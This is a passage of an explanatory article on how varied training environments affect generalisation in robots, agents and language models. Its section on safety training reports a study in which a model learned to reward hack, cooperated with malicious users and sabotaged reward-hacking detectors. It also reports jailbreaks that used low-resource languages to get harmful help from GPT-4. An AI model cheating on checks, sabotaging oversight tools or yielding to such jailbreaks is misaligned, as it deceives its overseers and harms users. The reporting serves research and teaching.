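Akkaya and colleagues tested whether this happened by training a second, small network to predict from the internal state whether a given value was above or below average. At the start of an episode, its predictions were close to guesses. A few seconds later, it was right about the cube's size more than 80% of the time. It was right about the cube's mass only 50% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that mass matters less for turning the faces of a cube. A network trained to rotate a solid block held more information about mass,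 perhaps because it tossed the block to turn it.

A network can contain information without using it, so Akkaya and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The average flip eventually took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through, flips became slower and then sped up again. When they changed the physical values instead, the hand also failed more often for a while, probably because the network was still acting on the old values.

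Wider ranges went with better results on the real hand. The table shows breadth for the block task, measured as entropy per parameter in nats. A rise of 0.69 means the ranges are twice as wide on average. The last column gives the average number of target positions the real hand reached per trial.

| Network | Breadth of the ranges | Block size read correctly from memory | Targets reached by the real hand |
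|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.881 | 68% | 1.4 |
| Medium | −0.135 | 75% | 3.2 |
| Large | 0.126 | 79% | 13.3 |
| Extra large | 0.305 | 83% | 16.0 |

These rows differ in training time as well as breadth. The first three are snapshots of one training run after 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days, so the networks with wider ranges had also trained for longer. A better comparison is with a network that trained for 13.8 days on narrower ranges, which the researchers had chosen by hand and which had a breadth of at most −0.348. With that network, the real hand reached 2.7 targets. With the large network, which had the same training time and settings, it reached 13.3. The large network's ranges had widened automatically as it improved, so the gradual increase in difficulty may have helped too.

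The best network for the Rubik's cube trained for months. In two of ten trials, it completed a sequence equivalent to solving a fully scrambled cube, and in six it completed at least half of that sequence. Sensors built into the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the network had to estimate these angles from camera images instead, it reached the halfway point twice and never completed the full sequence.

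### What variety costs

Training an agent for many environments can make it worse in any one of them. Suppose the best force to apply to a cube is θ, which is spread evenly between −r and r around its usual value of 0, and applying a force a gives a loss of (a − θ)². A network trained only at θ = 0 has no loss there. A network trained on the whole range, but with no information about θ, does best with a = 0, and its average loss is r²/3, which quadruples when the range doubles.

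Memory reduces this loss. If the network can tell whether θ is in the upper or lower half of the range, which is one bit of information, it can aim for the middle of that half, and the average loss falls to r²/12. In the Rubik's cube experiments, the network's internal state gained about 0.9 bits of information on the cube's size in less than five seconds.

The same reasoning explains how variety could make an agent too cautious. Suppose some cups need a grip of 2 newtons and others need 6, and dropping a cup is much worse than gripping it too hard. A robot that can't tell the cups apart should use 6 newtons on all of them. If it can feel a cup start to slip, it can begin with a lighter grip.

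None of these experiments measured caution directly, but the monster game comes close. The agent kept collecting shields after the danger had passed because its training had too little variety and rarely included situations without danger. Longer and more varied episodes made it less cautious.

There is clearer evidence that varied training can lower performance on the training levels themselves. McKee and colleagues found that agents trained on more levels tended to do slightly worse on those levels. In CoinRun, the three-layer network's success on its training levels fell by 10 points as the number of levels rose from 100 to 16,000, whereas the deeper network's fell by less than 2. Much of the drop in CoinRun came from using a network that was too small for so many levels.

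The drop in training scores can also disappear as variety increases further. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins scattered around each level, the average score on training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The average score on new levels rose from 2.2 to 8.9 to 15.9 over the same three conditions. Cobbe and colleagues think that a large supply includes enough easy levels to prepare the agent for the hard ones.

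More varied training also takes longer. Akkaya and colleagues trained networks from scratch on four fixed sets of ranges, and training slowed as the ranges widened. They suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a network would never learn, because it would almost never earn a reward. Training was much faster when it started with a single environment and the ranges widened gradually.

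Whether varied training is worthwhile depends on where the agent will work. In simulation, the network trained with hand-chosen ranges reached 42.5 targets on the block task, and the one trained with wider ranges reached 40.5. On the real hand, the network with wider ranges reached over 10 more targets than the other. A developer whose agent will only play one known level can't expect that kind of gain.

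### How many homes does a robot need?

Many robots now learn by *imitation*, in which people demonstrate a task and a network learns to predict their actions. Each demonstration takes human time, so researchers must choose between recording more demonstrations in the same place and moving to a new one.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compares these choices for two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. People recorded demonstrations with hand-held grippers. One experiment used 32 objects in one place, another used one object in 32 places, and the main one used 32 places with a different object in each. The researchers trained networks on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these objects, places or pairs, with different numbers of demonstrations, and tested them on places or objects not in the training data. Testers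 scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

The gap between the average score and a perfect score approximately followed a power law:

1 − score = β · Xᵅ

Here X is the number of objects, places or place-object pairs, and α is negative, so the gap shrinks as X grows. For the mouse task, the researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. The score with 32 pairs was about 0.93, so the prediction implies that quadrupling the number of pairs roughly halves the gap. But each fit has only six points, none beyond 32, so the prediction is a long extrapolation.

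Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. The researchers recorded more than 6,400 demonstrations for each task in 16 places with four objects each, and performance levelled off at about 800. With 8, 16 and 32 place-object pairs, it levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Performance did not follow a clear power law in the number of demonstrations. More places improved the results even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the gain did not come simply from more data.

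New places were harder for the robots than new objects. After training on only eight objects in one place, they scored above 0.8 on new objects there in both tasks. The researchers therefore recommend collecting data in as many places as possible, with one new object and 50 demonstrations in each. They tested this advice on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the robots succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts across eight new places.

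These numbers depend heavily on the network's earlier training. Its visual part had already trained on a large collection of ordinary pictures. When the researchers instead trained this part from scratch on the robot data, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. When they kept the pre-trained part but didn't let it adapt to the robot data, the score was 0.00. Thirty-two places were therefore enough only for a network that had already learned from many other scenes. The places differed in lighting, background and clutter all at once, so the test is realistic but can't show which of these differences mattered.

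In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested household robots for the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The robots have wheels and two arms, and they put dishes in a sink, pack things into drawers, put laundry in a basket and make beds. The researchers trained networks on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations, with the same number of distinct examples for each network. They then tested the networks in mock homes that were not in the training data.

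Average performance generally improved with more training locations. To see how much of the remaining error came from unfamiliar homes, the researchers also trained a network on data from the test homes. It did about as well as the network trained on 104 other locations, so most of the robot's remaining mistakes probably had other causes, such as the difficulty of handling the objects.

About 100 homes may not be enough for every robot, because both networks had trained on data from other robots, some of it from many other homes, before learning from these locations. Without this earlier training, a network performed significantly worse, even when it had data from the test homes. In the full system, 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework.

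Different data sources also supplied different kinds of variety. Leaving out data from other robots, from either homes or laboratories, significantly reduced performance on the household tasks. Leaving out pictures and text from the web did not significantly affect those tasks, but it made the robot much worse at picking up kinds of objects missing from its robot data. Training in more locations also improved performance with these unfamiliar objects, though more slowly than with familiar kinds. Black and colleagues explain that every new home also brings new household items.

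Collecting data from every possible situation would be impossible because the combinations of physical conditions multiply, as *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out. Five conditions, such as camera angle and clutter, with ten possible values each would produce 100,000 combinations. The success with 32 places shows that a pre-trained network can manage without seeing most of them.

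Nie and colleagues try to avoid some of this data collection. Their system uses GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, to turn a few demonstrations into reusable skills. Each skill records what should change and how to check the result, and the system recalculates the position and grip from current measurements. The underlying models are not trained further for new tasks. The system succeeded in 92.4% of tests on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with seven kinds of altered conditions. This result does not show how much variety such a system needs in total, because Nie and colleagues did not vary the number of environments and their models had already been trained on large amounts of other data.

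## What does varied training do to language models?

Developers train language models on text from so many sources that nobody can count the environments. To measure the effect of variety, researchers either train small networks from scratch on artificial tasks or add a final stage of training to a finished model and vary only that stage. Small networks give cleaner results, but the final-stage experiments are closer to how companies build agents.

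### From recalling old tasks to solving new ones

In a 2023 paper, Raventós and others trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on regression problems instead of text. Each training sequence contained pairs of inputs and outputs, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The outputs followed the rule

yₖ = w·xₖ + noise

where the weights w stayed the same throughout a sequence. Each w counts as one task. The researchers drew a pool of M tasks from a Gaussian distribution, trained the network only on tasks from this pool, and tested it on new tasks from the same distribution.

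A network can do well in training by recalling the pool. It compares the pairs so far with every task wᵢ in the pool and averages those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σₖ(yₖ − wᵢ·xₖ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The network can also ignore the pool and estimate w from the pairs alone. The best way to do this for Gaussian tasks is *ridge regression*. If w is a single number drawn from N(0, 1), the estimate is

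ŵ = Σₖxₖyₖ / (Σₖxₖ² + σ²)

Suppose the pool contains only w = 1 and w = 2.8, and a new task has w = 2. As the pairs accumulate, recall approaches 2.8, the pool value closer to 2, while ridge regression approaches the correct value of 2.

For any finite pool, recall gives the lowest possible training error, because every training task comes from the pool. Networks trained on small pools behaved as if they were recalling training tasks, and they failed on new ones. But once the pool passed roughly 16,000 tasks, for a w with eight components, the networks behaved almost like ridge regression and could solve new tasks. Every network trained for the same number of steps, with less practice on each task when the pool was larger, so the improvement came from variety and not from extra training. A plausible reason is that recall gains less over ridge regression as the pool grows, while the network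 has to store more tasks to use it.

In 2025, Carroll and others reported that with an intermediate number of tasks, a network first behaves like ridge regression and then specialises in the pool as training continues, so the threshold depends on how long training lasts. In the same year, Goddard and others restricted the direction of w to one part of the possible range. Networks trained on a narrow part solved new tasks only inside it, while those trained on a wide enough part solved tasks from the whole range. Raventós and others had varied the number of tasks but not their range, so their tests never left the training distribution. The outputs in their tasks were also always linear in the inputs, and a network that has learned ridge regression on x could not fit y = x².

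### Agents in many worlds

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents in worlds that other AI systems build. Each world is a database with tools for reading and changing it. To book a flight, for example, an agent might look up the free seats, make the booking and update a calendar, and each step changes what the agent finds at the next.

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 such worlds with 19,822 tools. They took themes from descriptions of online services, tool manuals and product plans. One AI agent searched the web for data on each theme, and another wrote the tools. The researchers kept a task only if a test agent reached a consistent answer in at least two of five attempts. During training, a program or a second model checked the agent's work and gave the reward.

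They then compared training on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 worlds. The tests involved managing a database, searching the web, making a series of function calls, and serving airline customers. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest jumps came between 10 and 100 worlds and between 100 and 500, with smaller gains after that.

Not all of this rise is due to variety. The score for 0 worlds matches that of the original model, Qwen3-8B, before this training, so the first step of the comparison adds training as well as worlds. Dong and colleagues also do not state that they held total training constant as the number of worlds grew. The web search score alone rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for about half of the average gain. The tests came from other groups' benchmarks but were similar to the training worlds, since both involved calling tools and tracking what had changed.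 The score on a set of simpler function calls fell from 90.2% to 83.3%.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, trained models on far fewer worlds, 85 in all, from fields such as travel, finance and office work, and also on random subsets of 50 and 75. Scores on a benchmark of multi-step function calls rose with the number of worlds for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Going from 50 to 75 worlds raised scores more than going from 75 to 85, which they interpret as diminishing returns. But the first step adds 25 worlds and the second only 10, so a constant gain per world would produce the same pattern. They used the same training procedure for each subset, but a smaller subset also meant less training data unless the remaining worlds supplied extra conversations.

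The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after training on three collections of worlds from different projects. Scores are percentages, and the last column is the average over four tool-use benchmarks.

| Collection | Worlds | Training tasks | Multi-step function calls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 33.5 | 24.1 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 40.8 | 25.5 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 45.0 | 29.6 |
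| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 48.5 | 30.8 |

The smallest collection gave the best results, but the three groups also built their worlds, tasks and rewards differently, so this doesn't mean that fewer worlds are better. The table shows that differences in how groups build and use worlds can outweigh a sixfold difference in the number of worlds. With the 8-billion-parameter model, though, EnvScaler did better than EnvFactory on multi-step calls, by 51.9% to 49.0%. Training on EnvFactory also raised that model's score on airline customer service from 32.0% to 44.0% but lowered its score on telephone customer service from 21.9% to 13.2%.

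### New problems or different problems

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to write programs. It defines four environments that can all use the same piece of code, such as a function f that doubles a number and adds 1. In *induction*, the model is given pairs such as 1 → 3 and 2 → 5 and has to write f. In *deduction*, it is given f and the input 4 and has to predict the output, 9. In *abduction*, it is given f and the output 9 and has to find an input that produces it. In *fuzzing*, it looks for a valid input that makes a test of f fail.

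Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 81,000 real programming problems instead of 25,000 improved its scores only slightly, and they levelled off early in both cases. A second experiment added 20,000 artificial problems to the 25,000 real ones and kept the total amount of training the same, so the model practised each problem less often. This improved scores on new programming problems for all three models tested. The mixed set also led to better scores than the 81,000 real problems on most measures of programming.

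The programming tests resembled the training, so Sancaktar and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics problems, which were less similar to it. Training on the artificial problems helped two of the three models on the mathematics problems.

The artificial problems differed from the real ones in more than variety. A larger model wrote each problem, then made it harder or easier over six rounds based on how often a weaker version of the model could solve it. Difficult problems therefore often came with easier versions, which may help a model learn in steps. A more direct test of variety compared artificial problems that started from solutions to the real problems with ones that started from random snippets of public code. With difficulty matched, those from random snippets led to higher scores on new programming problems.

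### When worlds get in each other's way

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of training worlds while holding total training constant at 7,680 samples, which none of the other experiments on the number of worlds clearly did. They used a pool of 200 worlds, including mazes, card games, sudoku and graph problems, in which the model has to read the situation from a picture. They set aside 30 worlds for testing and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on growing numbers of the others.

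The scores went up and down as worlds were added, with no steady gain. In a related comparison, the untrained model solved 13.8% of one-step tasks in the unfamiliar worlds. Training on 30 worlds drawn evenly from the pool's categories raised this to 17.9%, and training on all 170 available worlds raised it to 17.6%. On tasks with several steps, both trained models did slightly worse than the untrained one.

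When the total number of training samples is fixed, adding worlds reduces the samples per world, from 256 with 30 worlds to 48 with 160. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 256 samples for every world. Success in unfamiliar worlds peaked at 36.4% with 60 training worlds and fell to 23.6% with 160. Success in familiar worlds peaked at 66.3% with 40 and fell to 42.1% with 160. Less practice per world cannot explain these drops. However, the 36.4% peak is hard to reconcile with the paper's other experiments, where the same model, working from pictures without extra help in text, never exceeded 22.1% on one-step tasks in unfamiliar worlds. The trend is therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

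*Negative transfer* means that training on one task makes a model worse at another. To find out whether pictures caused it, Zhu and colleagues made text versions of six worlds, with the same rules and problems. They trained one model on each world separately and one model on all six together. In the text version, the average score fell from 70.4% with separate training to 69.5% with mixed training, a relative drop of 1.3%. With pictures, it fell from 48.4% to 43.2%, a relative drop of 10.7%.

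The sudoku world accounts for nearly half of the drop with pictures. Without it, the relative drop is about 8%, still well above the figure for text. Every run had the same number of samples, so the mixed model had only a sixth as much practice in each world as the separate models. Some of the 10.7% drop may therefore reflect less practice and not interference. The untrained model averaged 22.1% with pictures, so mixed training still kept four-fifths of the gain from separate training.

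Training on each world separately shows which worlds help or harm each other. In one world the model rotates a grid of numbers, and in another it reads a grid in a spiral. With pictures, training only on rotation raised the spiral score from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly more than training on the spiral task itself did. Training on questions about noughts and crosses lowered the rotation score from 25.0% to 22.1%. In the text version, training on any of the three grid tasks (rotating, reading in a spiral and counting rectangles) lowered the noughts and crosses score by 4 to 6 percentage points.

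Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients. A gradient g lists how a world's training error changes with each of the network's parameters, and training moves the parameters a small step against it. A step of size η against the gradient of world i changes the error in world j by about

−η gᵢ·gⱼ

The step therefore lowers the error in world j if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposing ones. Mixed training follows the average of the gradients. If two worlds have gradients of equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the error in each world falls (1 + c)/2 times as fast as it would if training used that world alone. This is full speed for c = 1, half speed for c = 0, and one-fifth speed for c = −0.6. If c is negative and one gradient is much longer than the other, the average step can raise the error in the world with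 the shorter gradient.

The picture versions produced more extreme cosines than the text versions, including several that were strongly negative. The rules were the same in both, so the difference must come from reading the pictures. This may also help explain why tool-using agents gained from more worlds while these models did not. Looking up records and tracking changes are useful in almost any world with a database, but finding the walls in a maze has little in common with reading a hand of cards. The studies also differed in their models and amounts of training, so this explanation remains a guess. Zhu and colleagues responded by selecting a smaller set of worlds that conflict less.

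### Tasks that make guessing useless

One well-chosen kind of task can matter more than many others. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on what Sancaktar and colleagues call abduction, in which the model is given a function's code and an output and must find inputs that produce that output. All the inputs and outputs were strings of digits.

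Most of the functions were *non-bijective*, meaning that several inputs can give the same output. One such function takes two digits a and b and returns |a − b| followed by |b − a|. Of the 100 possible inputs, 16 give 22, including 20, 31, 42 and 13, and all 16 are correct. A function is *bijective* if every output comes from exactly one input. For example, if a function reverses the digits and adds 1 to each, with 9 becoming 0, only 11 gives 22.

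The model trained on 18 non-bijective functions with outputs of four to six digits and had to give two correct inputs for each. It was about 90% accurate on six new functions under the same conditions. The researchers then made the problems harder by asking for more answers, lengthening the outputs, or both. The model's accuracy was 6.0% on the hardest test, which used functions whose outputs are longer or shorter than their inputs. No function in training had this property.

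A second model was trained with the same configuration, except that its data included one bijective task for every non-bijective one. It did no better under familiar conditions, but it was 25.2% accurate on the functions that change the length. Over three runs with different random seeds and data, accuracy on these functions averaged 5.3% without the bijective tasks and 21.7% with them. The bijective tasks required a single answer and never changed the length, so in those respects they were less like the test than the non-bijective tasks were.

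The two models solved problems in different ways. A model can *derive* an input by working backwards through the function one digit at a time, or *enumerate* by guessing whole inputs and checking each. Under familiar conditions, the first model derived 85% of its answers. On the functions that change the length, this fell to 48%, and many of its failures were lists of guesses that continued until the model reached the limit on response length. The second model derived 92% of its answers on those functions. A separate language model classified the answers, and it agreed with the researchers on 96 of 100 sampled answers.

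Bijective tasks favour derivation because guessing almost never succeeds. With five digits, a random guess at the only correct input has a 1 in 100,000 chance. A non-bijective function may have many correct inputs, so guessing earns a reward more often, and training has less reason to discourage it. Pang and Wang express this as the amount of information needed to find an answer:

D = log₂(number of possible inputs / number of correct inputs)

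In the two-digit example, D is 2.6 bits for the non-bijective function and 6.6 bits for the bijective one. Checking a wrong guess rules out one input, while deriving a digit rules out nine-tenths of the remaining inputs.

The reward depends only on the final answer, but it can still favour one way of working over another. Let p be the probability that the model will answer correctly, given what it has written so far. Pang and Wang show that, on average, training credits each word or symbol with the change it makes to p. Over a whole answer, these changes add up to the reward minus the starting value of p. A derived digit raises p considerably, while a failed guess barely changes it, so training reinforces derivation.

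If this account is right, other ways of making guesses less useful should have a similar effect. The researchers cut the length limit from about 8,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and, separately, forbade certain digits in certain positions. Both changes made the model derive its answers more often, but it was less accurate overall with either change than with added bijective tasks.

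They also tested whether any kind of extra variety would have worked. Adding a second set of non-bijective functions, to match the mixed model's number of training functions, did not improve accuracy on the harder tests. The new functions varied the rules, but guessing could still work on all of them.

With three bijective tasks for every non-bijective one, the model derived its answers most often but was less accurate than with equal numbers of each. It made more arithmetic mistakes and had less practice at finding several answers to one problem. So varied training can teach a model a more general method while giving it too little practice in carrying it out.

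These results come from one base model, which Pang and Wang chose because it could learn the task without finding it too easy. Another model reached only 27.1% under familiar conditions, and a third reached 97.8% after 20 training steps. The pattern also held for a different set of functions. On six mathematics benchmarks, the first model averaged 35.9% and the mixed one 39.8%, compared with 35.1% before this training. This gain is uncertain because some of the benchmarks are small. On AIME 2025, which has 30 competition problems, the rise from 0% to 10% amounts to three problems.

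### Variety in safety training

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests and to behave honestly. If most of this training consists of conversations, it cannot distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in conversations. Both would earn the same rewards, just as running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward during training in CoinRun.

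In a November 2025 Anthropic paper, MacDiarmid and others taught a model ways to *reward hack*, which means earning a reward by fooling the check instead of doing the task. They then trained it in real programming environments that Anthropic had used to train its own models, and it learned to cheat there. It also began to misbehave in ways that this training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

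Next they gave the model safety training using ordinary chat. It behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Anyone who had tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked. More diverse safety training was effective against the misbehaviour.

That last result has two possible explanations. Varied safety training may teach a rule that holds in every setting, just as a large enough pool of regression tasks led to ridge regression. Or it may simply cover more settings, so that work as an agent is no longer new to the model. To test which is right, researchers would have to leave one kind of setting out of training, for example by training a model on chat and programming and then testing it as an agent that uses a web browser. Either explanation gives developers who know where a model will be used a reason to include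 those settings in safety training, but only the first offers much reassurance about settings that nobody thought of.

Language is another condition that hardly varies in some safety training. In 2023, Yong and others translated harmful English requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu. When they tried several of these languages for each request, GPT-4 gave harmful help with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. They attributed the gap to safety training that neglected such languages. The experiment changed only the language of the test, so it does not show how much training in other languages would close the gap. The result also comes from GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

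Two remedies besides variety worked in Anthropic's experiments. One was to prevent the model from cheating. The other, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks. The model then still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour, although its programming environments were unchanged. How a model behaves in new settings therefore depends on how developers describe its training tasks as well as on how many kinds of task it is trained on.

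## Must a system that copes with many environments have learned the causes?

Agents and language models trained in varied environments sometimes cope well with new ones, although nobody gave them a causal graph. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it makes nearly the best choice under a large set of changes to its environment. Correlations alone would not be enough. An outsider can recover the causal model just from the agent's choices.

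A similar claim dates back to 1970, when Conant and Ashby published their "good regulator theorem". People often cite it as proof that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system. Richens and Everitt point out that it shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and that response could be the same for every state.

### Regret and local interventions

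Richens and Everitt measure competence by *regret*, which is how far an agent's expected score, or *utility*, falls below the best possible score in the same environment. Stable predictors meet a different standard. In the running example with g = 1, the best predictor from both features has an error of 0.5, while the stable predictor, which uses only X₁, has an error of 1.0. If utility is minus the squared error, the stable predictor has a regret of 0.5. Suppose that a sensor fault flips the sign of X₂ and the system is told about it. The best response is to switch to (X₁ − X₂)/2, which again has an error of 0.5. The fault doesn't affect the stable predictor, but its regret is still 0.5. To have no regret in either case, a system needs information about how X₂ relates to Y, which a predictor that ignores X₂ lacks.

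The changes in the theorem are *local interventions*, each of which replaces a variable's value with a new one by a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable. The rule might set the variable to a constant, add 2 to it, or swap true and false. Such rules make sense for any causal graph, whereas a change that made Y respond to X would create a loop if Y already caused X. A *mixture* of local interventions picks one at random with given probabilities.

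### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose that a robot has to choose a firm or a light grip before it touches a cup. It scores 1 for a firm grip on a greasy cup or a light grip on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. An outsider knows this rule but does not know how often cups are greasy, or whether frying food in the kitchen makes any difference. In fact, a cup is dry 70% of the time when nobody has been frying and 10% of the time when somebody has. (These probabilities come from an abstract example by Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.)

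The outsider first bans frying and tells the robot. The robot chooses the light grip, because most cups are now dry. If the outsider instead greases every cup, the robot chooses the firm grip. The outsider then mixes these interventions, banning frying with probability q and greasing the cup with probability 1 − q. A cup is now dry with probability 0.7q, so the light grip is better only if 0.7q is more than ½. The robot's choice flips at q = 5/7. The outsider can see the flip and solve for the unknown probability:

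P(dry | no frying) × 5/7 = ½, so P(dry | no frying) = 0.7

Next, the outsider makes sure somebody is always frying, and the robot chooses the firm grip. Mixing this with an intervention that dries every cup makes the choice flip at q = 5/9, so a cup is greasy with probability ½ ÷ 5/9 = 0.9 and dry with probability 0.1. Since 0.1 differs from 0.7, frying affects whether cups are greasy.

The outsider can even work out how often people fry, which the robot never observes. Suppose the outsider leaves the frying alone, mixes in cup-drying, and finds the choice flips at q = 5/6. Cups in the unaltered kitchen are then greasy with probability 0.6 and dry with probability 0.4. If nobody fries a fraction p of the time, then 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4, so p = 0.5 and people fry half the time.

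The general calculation has the same form. Let Δ be the unknown advantage of one choice over another under some intervention, and let Δ′ be its advantage when the outsider fixes every variable at a value that reverses the agent's preference. The choice flips when

qΔ + (1 − q)Δ′ = 0, so Δ = −Δ′(1 − q)/q

The outsider can calculate Δ′ from the utility function. The proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works upstream, using the probabilities already found to solve for the next ones. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the same intuition. An agent that keeps its utility high despite disturbances must know how the direct causes affect the utility, how their own causes affect them, and so on up the graph.

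### The theorem and its simulation

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not change the variables that its utility depends on, and that no single policy is best in every environment. Under these conditions, the best policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. This holds for almost all decision tasks. The exceptions occur only when the numbers are finely tuned, for example when a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average, so the agent has no reason to react to it.

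Real agents are not perfect, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the agent's regret never exceeds a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ. Under the ban on frying, a robot with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch grips anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75. The outsider would then estimate the probability of a dry cup as between 0.67 and 0.74 instead of exactly 0.7. The recovered graph may leave out weak causal links, but it contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an approximate causal model can work out low-regret choices under such changes, for any utility that depends on the modelled variables.

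They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated worlds. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, with an arrow between them in one direction or the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. Even when the agent's regret could be as much as 30% of the difference in expected utility between the decisions, the method found the correct direction of the arrow in about 90% of the worlds. Random guessing would find it in half.

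Richens and Everitt, however, calculated these agents' choices instead of training the agents. They found the best decision in each world and replaced it with a random choice whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. The simulation therefore shows that an outsider can recover a causal model from an imperfect agent's choices, but it does not test whether training would produce such an agent.

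### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes an agent that copes with far more changes than any training set contains. A variable with two values has four local interventions: leave it alone, swap the values, or set it to one value or the other. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, and infinitely many mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. The theorem does not apply to the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, because they failed when one variable changed.

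The agent also knows which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because an agent that can cope without this information could also cope when given it, by ignoring it. Any knowledge an agent needs when it has the information, it therefore also needs when it doesn't.

What one can conclude depends more on how the agent adapts. The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She may know from the start how to adjust her decisions, or she may work it out by trial and error on the new ward. If she ends up making good decisions under every such change, those decisions reveal the causal structure in both cases, but she knew that structure before she moved only if she could adjust from the start. So if a network keeps training after each change, the theorem does not show that it had a causal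 model beforehand.

Even for an agent that does not retrain, "having learned a causal model" means only that its choices contain the same information as one. A table with a good choice for each of a vast number of interventions would very nearly meet this definition, even if nothing in it looked like a graph. The information also covers only variables that affect the utility, including those that matter only because they affect what the agent observes, such as the cause of a smell that warns the robot of grease. A cup's colour would be missing if it affected neither the score nor anything the robot observes.

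Richens and Everitt also do not claim that varied training produces competence. Training on many environments favours learning the causes, but an agent can learn them only if the data distinguish them from the alternatives. Suppose a model has seen unlimited data on X and Y from one environment, and the data fit both X → Y and Y → X. If the correct choices under later changes to X and Y depend on the direction, no training method can guarantee low regret under all those changes. Some unlabelled data from the new environments may settle the direction, because an intervention on Y changes the distribution of X only if Y affects X.

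### When decisions change the world

The original theorem does not cover most of what robots do, because robots change their surroundings, for example by picking up a cup. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version that covers such actions. "Mediation" means that the agent's action affects its utility through the state of the world. An earlier workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan on the same result gives the example of a sprinkler controller, which gains utility when the grass is wet and loses utility when it uses water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler wet the grass.

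Their algorithm uses flips in the agent's choices in the same way as Richens and Everitt's. But the workshop version assumes that the outsider already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else causes them, and with what probabilities. For the sprinkler, that includes how watering and rain affect the grass. The algorithm then recovers the rest of the graph, such as the link between month and rain. So the outsider must already know some of the consequences of the agent's actions, which are what one would most like to learn from a competent agent.

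The workshop version also assumes that the agent makes perfect choices, rather than choices with small regret. Recovering the model takes a lot of work, because the number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the worst-case estimate, going from 10 to 20 yes-or-no variables makes consulting the agent take about 4,000 times as long and the rest of the calculation about 8 million times as long.

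The choices of one robust agent may be enough to recover the causal model of a world that contains several agents. If the other agents follow fixed policies, the outsider can treat their decisions as ordinary variables and use the recovered model to calculate the best policies for all of them. Ceriscioli and Mohan also extend the method to decisions over time by applying it to two consecutive moments, which assumes that the same rules hold at every moment. On a farm, for example, two days in the rainy season would suggest that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture, because the soil is already wet, but that conclusion would be wrong in the dry season.

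An agent that does not know how its environment has changed has to infer the change. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, describe an agent that keeps a probability for each combination of current state and possible change and updates these probabilities as it acts. They prove that a standard family of planning methods still works for such an agent. The agent starts with a causal model, so the result does not show that an agent must learn one.

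Even unlimited observations may not show which change occurred. If a fair coin starts landing heads three-quarters of the time, a device may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning all of the tails into heads and half of the original heads into tails. Both devices produce the same results with a fair coin. But with a coin that always lands heads, the first device would change nothing, while the second would make heads and tails equally likely.

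### Changing the goals instead of the environment

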